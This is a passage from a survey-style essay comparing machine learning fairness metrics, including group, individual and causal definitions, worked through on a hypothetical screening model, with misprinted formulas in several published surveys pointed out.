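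Wachter and colleagues developed the scheme for European Union law, which they argue aims at "substantive equality". This means removing the obstacles that disadvantaged groups face, as well as applying the same rules to everyone. A minimum height for a job treats all applicants alike but excludes more women than men. An employer can defend such a rule only by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate, as physical requirements for firefighters may be. Because preserving existing inequality conflicts with the law's purpose, they recommend bias-transforming metrics.

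Wachter and colleagues' own account of the law reveals a difficulty with that advice. They distinguish equal opportunity from positive action. Positive action aims for equal results, such as an even split of Catholic and Protestant police officers in Northern Ireland, and can leave the selection procedure as it was. Equal opportunity means changing the procedure, for instance by relying less on recommendation letters. Both can lead to equal selection rates, so you can't tell from statistical parity which one an employer has pursued. A gap in selection rates doesn't settle the legal question either, because the employer may be able to justify it.

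### Formal models

*An Ontology for Fairness Metrics* (Franklin, Bhanot and colleagues, 2022) presents fairness metrics as an ontology, a set of definitions and relationships that software can process. It was built because non-experts struggle to choose among metrics whose names vary between papers. The ontology treats notions and metrics as separate classes and links them. For example, "Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistical parity" is a metric for the notion of statistical parity, and measures the largest distance between a group's distribution of predictions and the overall distribution.

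An ontology can hold several classifications at once, so there is no need to choose one principle. The ontology by McGuinness and colleagues records whether a notion works with any algorithm or only a particular one, and which evaluation metrics it mainly relies on. It also lists alternative names, so a search for "acceptance rate", "benchmarking" or "demographic parity" leads to the same entry. Given a model's evaluation results, reasoning software can infer which notions the model satisfies.

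The list's coverage is uneven, with dozens of notions and metrics for clustering, where a program sorts data into groups without recorded outcomes, but no entry for counterfactual fairness. What Verma and Rubin call causal discrimination appears as "individual fairness for regression". One definition still contains a drafting note from one author to the others. Franklin, Bhanot and colleagues evaluated the ontology by using it to guide the assessment of a single model of synthetic data, which shows that it can work but not that it helps non-experts choose better.

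Mendez and Kampik use a more abstract model, called "AR", which consists of agents, resources and the attributes of each. An outcome is a list of who receives what, and a fairness measure turns any outcome into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means fair. A fairness notion is a measure that can only be 0 or 1. The model covers loans, child care subsidies and internet bandwidth, along with economic measures of inequality. For a group of six people who receive 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100 units, a measure based on the Gini index gives 0.50 and one based on the Theil index gives 0.57. The Gini index compares each person with everyone else, the Theil index compares each person with the average, and neither needs a sensitive attribute.

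A definition can be wrong even when it is written in a common notation. For a system like COMPAS, Mendez and Kampik measure "equalized odds" by how strongly being a false positive correlates with race. Equalized odds requires both the false positive and false negative rates to match across groups, but this measure leaves out false negatives. It also counts false positives among everyone in a group, while the false positive rate counts them only among people with a negative outcome. In the screening model, where equalized odds holds exactly, the formula gives about 0.09 instead of 0. A perfect correlation gives a value of 1, which is supposed to mean perfectly fair in their system.

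### Three metrics in different families

The table follows three metrics through the schemes. The last two rows apply the principles directly.

| | Counterfactual fairness | Causal discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Rubin | Causal | Individual | Statistical |
| Hort and colleagues | Causal reasoning | Similarity | Predicted probabilities and actual outcomes |
| Caton and Haas | Individual and counterfactual | Not listed | Group (sufficiency) |
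| Who is compared? | A person and an altered version | A person and an altered version | Groups |
| Does an exact copy of the records pass? | Not always | Not always | Always |

The surveys classify calibration the most consistently of the three, since all of them treat it as a comparison of groups and their labels differ only in detail. Causal discrimination has the most misleading name, because neither survey that lists it puts it in the causal family. Hort and colleagues found publications that call it "counterfactual fairness", so a reader who sees that term has to check whether the paper uses a causal model.

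In the bottom row, an exact copy of the records fails the causal discrimination check if two people who differ only in sex have different recorded outcomes. But a model can pass by ignoring sex and still carry over much of the inequality in the records by relying on working hours.

### Do all the families rest on one idea?

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (Poe and El Mestari, 2023) argues that the usual division into group, individual and causal fairness is misleading. Poe and El Mestari see only one conception of fairness in the metrics, that groups should have similar outcomes when this benefits an underprivileged group. Causal metrics use different techniques for the same goal. Individual fairness is not a separate conception, because "treat similar people similarly" means nothing until someone defines similarity, which already requires an idea of what is fair.

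Their wider argument depends heavily on this. Where groups really differ, they say, an accurate model will produce different outcomes for them, so making the outcomes similar must reduce accuracy. If every fairness metric requires similar outcomes, satisfying any of them has the same effect.

Individual fairness is distinct from group fairness, even though a similarity rule needs outside judgement, as Poe and El Mestari rightly point out. In the loan example, applicants 2 and 3 belong to the same group, and rejecting only one of them is unfair whatever happens to the other group. One of the proposals they cite takes the outside judgement from group metrics, but they also note that some researchers want experts in the field to define similarity. A lending expert's rule could allow very different acceptance rates between groups.

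The best counterexample to Poe and El Mestari's argument is the model that copies the "qualified" column. It selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other, so the outcomes are not similar, yet it satisfies equalized odds and is perfectly accurate. Poe and El Mestari could reply that error rates are also outcomes in a broader sense. But then the conflict with accuracy is no longer inevitable, because a model without errors has equal error rates. Their argument works for statistical parity, the metric they use to illustrate it, but not for all the metrics in the collection.

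Some unfairness also remains when outcomes are equal. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel out and the selection rates match. To detect this, Ferrara and co-authors train a second model to predict a person's group from the explanation of the decision alone. If it does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. This test still compares groups, but it compares the explanations of decisions rather than the outcomes.

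The formulas do not require the benefit to go to an underprivileged group, so the people who choose and apply a metric decide whom it should protect. A difference in selection rates is equally large whichever group is ahead, and Hort and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use its absolute value, which hides which group is ahead.

Poe and El Mestari are right that the three labels make the metrics seem more varied than they are. Of Verma and Rubin's 20 definitions, 13 compare statistics between groups, and the four causal ones also concern the influence of a sensitive attribute. Surveys therefore mostly offer different ways to compare groups.

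## Which group metrics do the surveys cover, and do they define them alike?

Eleven metrics make up most of the group entries in the general surveys. The table applies them to the screening model, where n is the size of the group. In the third row, "qualified" again means holding the required licence. The last three rows use hypothetical scores of 0.8 for everyone the model selected and 0.2 for everyone it rejected.

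| Metric | Quantity compared | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | (TP + FP) / n | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Disparate impact ratio | (TP + FP) / n | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.64 (ratio) |
| Conditional statistical parity | (TP + FP) / n, with and without a licence | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 and 0 |
| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
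| Equalized odds | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 and 0 |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Overall accuracy equality | (TP + TN) / n | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Treatment equality | FN / FP | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Calibration | Share qualified at scores 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.06 | 0.30 and 0.14 |
| Balance for the positive class | Average score of the qualified | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
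| Balance for the negative class | Average score of the unqualified | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The model passes six of these and fails five. No model could pass all of them when the base rates differ this much, but some of the results also depend on which survey's formula one uses.

### What six surveys include

The next table shows which of six surveys define each metric. Five have come up already. The sixth, *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020), puts a smaller set of metrics into common notation to work out how they relate mathematically. "Mentioned" means that a metric appears only by name or as part of another metric.

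| Metric | Verma and Rubin | Mehrabi and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | Caton and Haas | Makhlouf and colleagues | Hort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Disparate impact ratio | Absent | Absent | Absent | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Conditional statistical parity | Defined | Defined | Absent | Absent | Defined | Absent |
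| Equal opportunity | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Equalized odds | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Predictive parity | Defined | Absent | Defined | Mentioned | Defined | Mentioned |
| Overall accuracy equality | Defined | Absent | Absent | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Treatment equality | Defined | Defined | Absent | Defined | Defined | Absent |
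| Calibration | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Balance (both classes) | Defined | Mentioned | Defined | Defined | Defined | Absent |

Only statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration appear in all six surveys. Hort and colleagues describe only some of the 109 metrics they counted, so a metric marked "absent" in their column may still have been used.

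Predictive parity is the most serious omission from the list by Mehrabi and colleagues. Someone who audited the screening model's decisions with that list would find equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, but would have no metric to show that the people selected from group B are much less likely to be qualified. The list includes calibration, which covers a similar question, but an auditor can't check calibration without the model's scores.

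### Selection rates

Statistical parity and disparate impact don't use the true outcome, so they can't show whether the model selected suitable people. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an employer who chooses carefully among male applicants and picks female applicants at random. The selection rates can be equal, but the women hired will tend to do worse in the job. The employer can then use their poor record against later female applicants.

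Conditional statistical parity compares people who share a legitimate factor, L:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, S = B), for every value l

A model fails if even one comparison is unequal. In a small hiring example by Makhlouf and colleagues, the legitimate factors are education and experience. The model selects the only two applicants with high levels of both, a man and a woman. Among four applicants with low levels, it selects both men but only one of the two women, so it fails.

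Mehrabi and colleagues write the condition for L = 1 only. Suppose L = 1 means that an applicant has a licence, and a model selects 80% of licensed applicants in both groups, but 40% of unlicensed applicants in group A and none in group B. The model would satisfy their formula, which doesn't cover unlicensed applicants.

The surveys also don't say how to combine many comparisons into one number. When Verma and Rubin compared similar credit applicants, they controlled for four factors, which have many possible combinations. Yet they report only one selection rate for each sex and don't explain how they calculated it.

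### Error rates

Equal opportunity covers only people whose true outcome is positive, so it can miss unequal treatment of everyone else. In an example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a model selects half of the qualified applicants of each sex, which satisfies equal opportunity. But it also selects 94 of the 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman. The model violates equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates.

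Since equalized odds has two parts, anyone who wants a single number for it has to combine two gaps. In the October 2023 preprint of their survey, Hort and colleagues add them:

(FPR of A − FPR of B) + (TPR of A − TPR of B)

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Half of this sum is the "average odds difference", which *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) uses to measure equalized odds. Benítez-Peña and colleagues use the same average in their February 2026 preprint and require it to be close to zero.

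The trouble is that gaps with opposite signs cancel. If the true positive gap is +0.2 and the false positive gap is −0.2, the sum is zero, although the model fails both parts of equalized odds. This can easily happen in practice. A higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate both mean fewer mistakes, so the gaps have opposite signs whenever a model is better at judging one group in both respects. In the extreme case, a model makes no mistakes about group A and tosses a coin for everyone in group B:

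True positive gap = 1 − 0.5 = +0.5

False positive gap = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

Sum = 0

By this formula, the coin-tossing model satisfies equalized odds perfectly. The signed sum measures whether the model selects one group more often than the other after taking outcomes into account. A model can show no such difference and still be far less accurate for one group.

Caton and Haas list a metric with the opposite weakness. "Equalizing disincentives" subtracts each group's false positive rate from its true positive rate and compares the results. The coin-tossing model fails this test because it gets 1 for group A and 0 for group B. But a model whose true and false positive rates are both 0.2 higher for group A would pass. A model is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only if it passes both this test and the previous one.

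A simpler solution is to take the largest absolute gap, as *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) does, though it compares each group with the whole population. If the two groups have equal numbers of qualified people and equal numbers of unqualified people, the coin-tossing model's overall true positive rate is 0.75, and its largest gap is 0.25. Comparing the groups with each other gives 0.5. The same model can have an "equalized odds" value of 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the formula.

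An error in the worked example by Garg and colleagues shows another weakness of the signed sum. Their model has a true positive rate of 0.7 for an "orange" group of loan applicants and 0.4 for a "blue" group. Their table of counts gives false positive rates of 0.4 for orange and 0.2 for blue, but the text swaps the two. The signed sum is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 with the correct rates, but the swap reduces it to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and makes the model look much fairer. The sum of the absolute gaps is 0.5 in both cases.

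### Predictive parity

Predictive parity requires groups to have equal positive predictive values, the shares of selected people who are qualified. Conditional use accuracy equality also requires equal negative predictive values, the shares of rejected people who are unqualified. The screening model's negative predictive values are 80% in group A and 94% in group B, so it fails the second requirement as well as the first.

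Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe predictive parity correctly in words, but the formula they print is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1) ≈ 0

This is equal opportunity. The formula for predictive parity has Y and Ŷ the other way round:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = 0) − P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = 1) ≈ 0

The swap reverses the result for the screening model, whose gap is 0 by the first formula and 0.30 by the second. Anyone who programmed the printed version would measure equal opportunity twice and have no measure of sufficiency, since predictive parity is the only one Benítez-Peña and colleagues offer.

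Other authors use the name "predictive parity" differently on purpose. Garg and colleagues point out that some also require equal negative predictive values. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) uses the name for similar accuracy across groups, often measured by false positive or false negative rates. The screening model would meet that definition too.

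### Accuracy and the mix of mistakes

Overall accuracy equality requires the same share of correct predictions in each group:

P(Ŷ = Y | S = A) = P(Ŷ = Y | S = B)

In the 2020 preprint of their survey, Caton and Haas instead add the true positive rate to the true negative rate, the share of people with a negative outcome whom the model predicts to be negative. Accuracy is a weighted average of these two rates, and the weights depend on the base rate:

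Accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × true negative rate

Suppose the true positive rate is 0.9 and the true negative rate is 0.6 in both groups, with base rates of 50% and 20% as before. The sum is 1.5 for each group, so the model passes the printed formula. But the accuracies are different:

Group A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Group B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

The same numbers disprove a formal proposition, still in the June 2022 version of the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues, that equalized odds always implies equal overall accuracy. The survey also wrongly claims this of conditional use accuracy equality. If the positive predictive value is 0.9 and the negative predictive value is 0.6 in both groups, selection rates of 50% and 20% again give accuracies of 0.75 and 0.66. The error about equalized odds doesn't show up in the original screening model because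 its true positive and true negative rates are both 0.8, so its accuracy is 0.8 whatever the base rate.

Verma and Rubin make a different slip. Their formula gives the probability that someone both belongs to a group and gets a correct prediction, so the result depends on the size of the group. If group B had 200 applicants and the same rates, the formula would give 80 / 300 = 0.27 for group A and 160 / 300 = 0.53 for group B, although the model predicts correctly for 80% of each group. They evidently calculated the right quantity, though, because they report 0.68 for men and 0.71 for women, and two separate shares of the same population can't add up to more than 1.

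Treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups. The screening model wrongly rejects one person for each person it wrongly selects in group A, but only one for every four in group B. The ratio describes the mix of mistakes, not how common they are. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example in which the model is right about two of eight women and five of eight men, yet satisfies treatment equality because both groups have a ratio of 0.5.

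Verma and Rubin, like Makhlouf and colleagues, compute the ratio from the numbers of mistakes, while Caton and Haas divide the false positive rate by the false negative rate. In the screening model, both rates are 0.2 in both groups, so the ratio of rates is 1 in each group and the model passes. With the numbers of mistakes, the ratios are 1 and 0.25, so it fails. The version with rates also adds nothing to equalized odds, because any model that satisfies equalized odds passes it.

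Published values can be hard to reproduce even when the formula is agreed. Verma and Rubin report ratios of 0.56 for men and 0.62 for women in their credit data, but their other published rates imply about 0.45 and 0.48. They used ten-fold cross-validation, so averaging across test samples might explain the discrepancy.

### Metrics that use scores

Calibration requires people with the same score to have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group:

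P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = B), for every score r

A stricter condition, well-calibration, also requires this chance to equal the score. The screening model's scores meet this requirement for group A, where 80% of those who score 0.8 are qualified and 20% of those who score 0.2 are. The scores are too high for group B, where the corresponding shares are 50% and 6%.

Suppose instead that in each group, 60% of people who scored 0.8 were qualified. The model could then be calibrated, but it wouldn't be well-calibrated. Garg and colleagues explain that a suitable transformation of the scores removes this difference. Here, that would mean changing every score of 0.8 to 0.6.

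Few people have exactly the same score, so an auditor has to sort scores into bins. Verma and Rubin used 11 bins. At a score of about 0.7, 70% of both men and women had good credit. At about 0.1, 100% of men and 30% of women did. Verma and Rubin concluded that the model was calibrated for high scores but not for low ones. They don't say how many people were in each bin, though, and the 100% at such a low score may well come from only a few men.

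Hort and colleagues describe another method, "fair calibration", which divides each group into ten bins of equal size, so the third bin might cover scores from 0.2 to 0.3 in one group and 0.4 to 0.5 in the other. The method gives only a yes-or-no result, so it can't show that a model is calibrated for high scores alone.

Balance reverses the comparison, starting from people with the same outcome and averaging their scores:

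Positive class: E[R | Y = 1, S = A] = E[R | Y = 1, S = B]

Negative class: E[R | Y = 0, S = A] = E[R | Y = 0, S = B]

E stands for the average. In both groups of the screening model, 80% of qualified applicants score 0.8 and 20% score 0.2, which gives an average of 0.68. Garg and colleagues note that if the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the averages for the positive and negative classes are the true and false positive rates, so balance for both classes is the same as equalized odds. The two metrics are also equivalent in this model because it has only two possible scores.

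When scores vary more, balance can reveal differences between groups that don't show up in the decisions made at a particular threshold. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example with six women and six men, scored out of 10. Qualified women average about 7.2 and qualified men about 4.7. With a threshold of 5, the model selects three women and three men, and the true and false positive rates are the same for both sexes. If the employer lowered the threshold to 4, the model would select five women but still only three men.

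### Shared names and different meanings

Many of these metrics have several names in the surveys. The table lists the names that Verma and Rubin, Makhlouf and colleagues, and Garg and colleagues record.

| Metric | Other names |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Demographic parity, independence, group fairness, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking |
| Equal opportunity | False negative error rate balance |
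| Equal false positive rates | Predictive equality, false positive error rate balance |
| Equalized odds | Separation, error rate balance, conditional procedure accuracy equality, disparate mistreatment |
| Predictive parity | Outcome test |
| Calibration | Test-fairness, matching conditional frequencies |

A name with several meanings causes more trouble than extra names for one metric, because readers can look up an unfamiliar name but may not notice a second meaning. For example, *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) gives "disparate impact" as another name for statistical parity, while Caton and Haas, like Hort and colleagues, use it for the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates. When those rates are equal, their difference is 0 and their ratio is 1, so a "disparate impact of 0.1" could mean a small gap or a very large one.

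"Disparate mistreatment" has at least three meanings. Verma and Rubin use it as a synonym for equalized odds. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for unequal misclassification rates, and presents equal misclassification rates as a weaker condition that equalized odds guarantees. Equalized odds does not guarantee this if the misclassification rate is the overall share of mistakes, as the example with accuracies of 75% and 66% shows. Caton and Haas connect the term with unequal false positive rates. Makhlouf and colleagues first explain it as unequal misclassification rates, but later in the same survey list it as a synonym for equalized odds.

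The surveys are also inconsistent about calibration. Mehrabi and colleagues call a score "well-calibrated" if it meets the ordinary condition, while Garg and colleagues use both "well-calibrated" and "calibration within groups" for the strict condition. Caton and Haas first describe calibration as requiring similar false positive rates, but later give the correct formula. The screening model meets their first description but not the formula.

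### Differences and ratios

Authors who compare the same rates may report either their difference or their ratio. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, uses the absolute difference in selection rates, but notes that some institutions require the ratio to be at least 0.8. Hort and colleagues found both forms in the literature and repeated Žliobaitė's advice to avoid ratios because they are harder to interpret.

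Whether a model passes can depend on whether the groups are compared by difference or by ratio. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an American hiring guideline as a 20% limit on the difference between groups, but later connect the same kind of rule with a ratio of 0.8. The screening model, with a difference of 18 points and a ratio of 0.64, would pass the first version and fail the second.

When selection rates are low, a small difference between groups can correspond to a large ratio. If a scholarship goes to 5% of one group and 2% of another, the difference is three percentage points, but members of the first group are two and a half times as likely to get it. The difference is more useful for estimating how many people a gap affects, while the ratio shows how unequal the groups' chances are.

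The choice also affects whether a remedy seems to work. If the employer halves the number of people selected from each group, the rates fall from 50% and 32% to 25% and 16%. The difference shrinks from 18 points to nine, which looks like progress, but the ratio is still 0.64, so group B's chances relative to group A's haven't improved.

Ratios also depend on which decision counts as positive. The screening model rejects 50% of group A and 68% of group B. The difference is still 18 points, but the ratio of the smaller rejection rate to the larger is about 0.74. This matters in fields such as criminal justice, where one study may count the defendants a model labels dangerous and another those it labels safe.

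The choice of numerator also matters in a ratio. Makhlouf and colleagues divide the protected group's rate by the other group's and set only a minimum, so a model that heavily favoured the protected group would pass. The "p-rule" in the survey by Hort and colleagues uses the smaller of this ratio and its inverse, so it detects a gap in either direction but, like an absolute difference, doesn't show which group has the lower rate.

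These differences in definition make published results harder to compare. A difference of 0.18 in selection rates could come from rates of 50% and 32%, which have a ratio of 0.64, or from rates of 98% and 80%, which have a ratio of 0.82. A reader can convert between the difference and the ratio only if the study also reports the rates.

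## How do the surveys cover individual fairness?

Surveys vary widely in how fully they explain how to measure individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. A screening model can satisfy equalized odds and still select 56 of 70 licensed applicants while rejecting the other 14, who hold the same licence. Individual fairness metrics are meant to detect this kind of difference.

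### The Lipschitz condition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned the principle into a formula in 2012, in the definition known as fairness through awareness. For every pair of people i and j, it requires

D(i, j) ≤ d(i, j)

Here d measures how much the two people differ for the purposes of the decision, and D measures how much their chances of each outcome differ. This limit is a Lipschitz condition. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, so the distance between them is 0.01. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the distance doesn't account for wealth. The model gives the wealthier applicant a 90% chance of admission and the other 70%. The difference of 0.2 is twenty times the limit, so the model is unfair to this pair.

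The condition applies to each applicant's chance of being accepted, so a list of decisions may not be enough to check it. Suppose the distance between any two applicants with the same licence status is zero. A screening model that runs a lottery giving every licensed applicant an 80% chance treats them all alike. A fixed rule that always rejects the same 14 could produce the same decisions, but it violates the condition because those 14 have a chance of 0 and the other licensed applicants have a chance of 1.

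Thresholds make the condition very hard to meet. If two applicants are 0.02 apart and score 0.51 and 0.49, their scores satisfy it. But a threshold of 0.5 accepts one and rejects the other, a difference of 1. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that when people's features vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that meet the condition give everyone the same decision. This is true even if D may be up to any fixed multiple of d. Fleisher cites a similar objection from Johnson and Jordan, who argue that a distance-based rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age.

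The condition is either met or not. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) instead describes Dwork's measure as the number of pairs of similar people who receive the same classification. This is a different measure, because it needs a cutoff for who counts as similar and ignores degrees of similarity. If "similar" means having the same licence status, the screening data contain 10,800 such pairs, and 7,312 of them (68%) get the same decision. The share is more useful than the count, because the count grows with the dataset.

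### Consistency among neighbours

Hort and colleagues found that the most popular similarity metric was consistency, which compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for the k most similar people:

Consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |Ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ Ŷⱼ|

The outer sum covers all n people, and the inner sum covers person i's k nearest neighbours. Suppose the model selects an applicant and four of the applicant's five nearest neighbours. The applicant's prediction is 1 and the neighbours' average is 0.8, a difference of 0.2, so the applicant scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the model selected all five neighbours, the score would be 1. Consistency is the average of these scores over all n people.

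Hort and colleagues print a different formula:

1 − (1/(nk)) Σᵢ |Ŷᵢ − Σⱼ Ŷⱼ|

This formula subtracts the total of the neighbours' predictions from the person's prediction, when it should subtract their average. A selected applicant whose five neighbours are all selected gets 1 − |1 − 5| / 5 = 0.2, although the model has treated all six people alike. The table gives the scores for a selected applicant with five neighbours.

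| Neighbours selected | Correct formula | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

With five neighbours, the printed formula gives a selected applicant the best score when four of those neighbours were rejected. The two formulas agree for rejected applicants, because Ŷᵢ is zero. A model that rejects everyone therefore scores 1 by the printed formula, while a model that selects everyone scores 0.2.

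The mistake first appeared in the paper that introduced the metric, *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). The paper explains that values close to one mean that the model treats similar inputs similarly, which is true only of the version with the average. Readers can't tell from the misprint which version the experiments used. Waller and colleagues print the average correctly but leave out the subscripts that show whose prediction each symbol refers to.

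The surveys also differ on how to find the neighbours. Waller and colleagues say that consistency uses Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each feature. Hort and colleagues associate Zemel and colleagues' 2013 paper with a weighted form of Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. The paper's definition of consistency specifies neither. The choice can change who counts as a neighbour. Suppose one applicant differs from Alice by three years of work experience, and another by two years of experience and two of education. The first is closer by Manhattan distance (3 against 4), but the second is closer by unweighted Euclidean distance (about 2.8 against 3).

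A high consistency score doesn't rule out discrimination either. If men and women in a dataset have very different working hours and occupations, everyone's five nearest neighbours may be of their own sex. A model that selected every man and no women would then have perfect consistency.

### Changing the sensitive attribute

Causal discrimination, the test that changes "female" to "male" in Alice's record, uses a much narrower idea of similarity. To test a whole dataset, an auditor counts how many predictions change. The method requires no distance formula, but the auditor must be able to run the model on altered records.

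In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) regard this test as the best substitute for checking fairness through unawareness when a model's workings are hidden, because the test needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

In *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024) compared a plain logistic regression with two models trained for individual fairness, using the German credit data. They swapped applicants' sex, age group, or both, and measured how often the predictions stayed the same. They call this metric "prediction consistency", although it doesn't use neighbours. For some of these attributes, the plain model did as well as the other two, so a high score is poor evidence that fairness training has worked.

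The proposed alternative, a "fairness gain", measures how many more similar pairs with different true outcomes receive the same prediction after fairness training. Each pair that receives the same prediction includes exactly one wrong prediction, so a model can raise its score by making more mistakes.

Fleisher objects to the flip test for a different reason. A university might adjust its assessment of black applicants to correct for unequal access to test preparation. Any model that did this would fail the flip test, because its predictions would depend on race.

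The result can also depend on what else is in the record. Ceragioli and Primiero construct an example with 680 training records and two sensitive attributes, which could be sex and age. The positive rates are:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 90 / 100 (90%) | 180 / 240 (75%) | 79% |
| Older | 180 / 240 (75%) | 90 / 100 (90%) | 79% |
| Both | 79% | 79% | 79% |

If a model learns these rates, a query that gives only sex returns 79% for both women and men, and one that gives only age returns 79% for both age groups. Ceragioli and Primiero conclude that a model can be fair for each attribute separately but not for the two together. Their conclusion depends on leaving the other attribute blank in each query. An auditor with complete records would notice the problem by changing sex alone, which moves a younger woman's chance from 90% to 75%. The auditor would miss it by changing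 sex and age together, because an older man's chance is also 90%.

Ceragioli and Primiero propose a formal rule for deciding when a sensitive attribute makes no difference, based on a diagram of which features cause which. The attribute and the outcome must not directly cause each other, and the facts already known about the person must block every indirect connection between the attribute and the outcome. An auditor can apply the rule without trying every combination of values, but needs a correct diagram.

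### The generalized entropy index

In the formula that Caton and Haas give for the generalized entropy index, each person receives a benefit

bᵢ = Ŷᵢ − Yᵢ + 1

This is 2 for someone wrongly selected, 1 for anyone correctly classified and 0 for someone wrongly rejected. With μ as the average benefit, the index is

GEI = (1 / (nα(α − 1))) Σᵢ [(bᵢ / μ)^α − 1]

The number α sets how much weight large benefits receive. The screening model classified 160 people correctly, wrongly selected 26 and wrongly rejected 14, so

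μ = (160 × 1 + 26 × 2 + 14 × 0) / 200 = 1.06

With α = 2, the index is about 0.087. A model without errors would score 0. The Theil index is the α = 1 case, which needs a separate formula because the general one would divide by zero. For the same decisions, the Theil index is about 0.112, so published values are comparable only if they use the same α.

Caton and Haas mistakenly describe μ as the average prediction accuracy. For the screening model, μ is 1.06, but the accuracy is 0.80, and no accuracy can exceed 1.

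The formula also assumes that a positive prediction is good for the person. If the same model were choosing people for a tax investigation, being wrongly selected would be the worst result and should count as 0, and being wrongly passed over should count as 2. The index would then rise from 0.087 to 0.111 for the same predictions.

The index is the sum of inequality within groups and inequality between them. For the screening model, the part within groups is 0.086 and the part between groups is less than 0.002. Almost all the measured inequality is between people in the same group, which a comparison of group averages would miss. The small part between groups reflects a higher average benefit in group B, 1.12 against 1.00 for group A. Group B has a much lower selection rate, but more of its members were selected without being qualified.

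### Which surveys give a usable metric?

The table compares the metric lists in three surveys, using the 2020 preprint for Caton and Haas.

| Measure | Caton and Haas | Hort and colleagues | Waller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition | Absent | General principle only | In words, as a count of pairs |
| Consistency | Absent | Formula with an error | Correct formula |
| Causal discrimination | Absent | In words | Absent |
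| Generalized entropy index | Formula | Absent | Absent |

None of the three surveys states Dwork's inequality. Caton and Haas introduce individual fairness as everyone being treated equally, which leaves out similarity, and none of the metrics they list compares two different people who are similar. Hort and colleagues cover the most ways of defining similarity, but their one formula for individual fairness would give misleading results if implemented. Waller and colleagues give the shortest list and the most reliable formula.

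*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) lists two individual measures, Dwork's fairness through awareness and counterfactual fairness, which depends on a causal model. It says that both require a known sensitive attribute. Fairness through awareness doesn't always need one, since its distance between people can be based entirely on other features, as in Fleisher's admissions example.

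### Choosing a similarity measure

Individual metrics get less coverage than group metrics partly because they require a measure of similarity, and researchers have no agreed way to choose one. Zemel and colleagues, who include Dwork, acknowledge that the 2012 approach assumes this measure is already given, and that this to some extent turns the problem of defining fairness into the problem of defining a fair measure of similarity. Ben-David and colleagues add that people who apply the condition often choose whatever measure is easily available, without arguing that it suits the task.

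Hort and colleagues found many definitions of similarity in use. Some researchers treat people as similar if their recorded outcomes match, and others compare people by the largest difference in any single feature. Lahoti and colleagues built a network that links people who deserve the same treatment. Jung and colleagues asked stakeholders to judge whether two people should be treated alike.

Asking people to assess every pair is slow because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of records. The 1,000 German credit records contain 499,500 pairs. The Adult census dataset, the most widely used in Waller and colleagues' survey, has 48,842 records and almost 1.2 billion pairs. Human judges can assess only a tiny sample, so a program has to estimate the rest.

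Zemel and colleagues avoided human judges by having their model learn how much each feature should count when judging similarity. It learns separate weights for each group because the same achievement can mean different things in different groups. High grades in economics may predict success at university well in one community, while excellence in sports may be the best predictor in another. But the model learns these weights partly by trying to predict recorded outcomes, so unfair records can influence which people it treats as similar.

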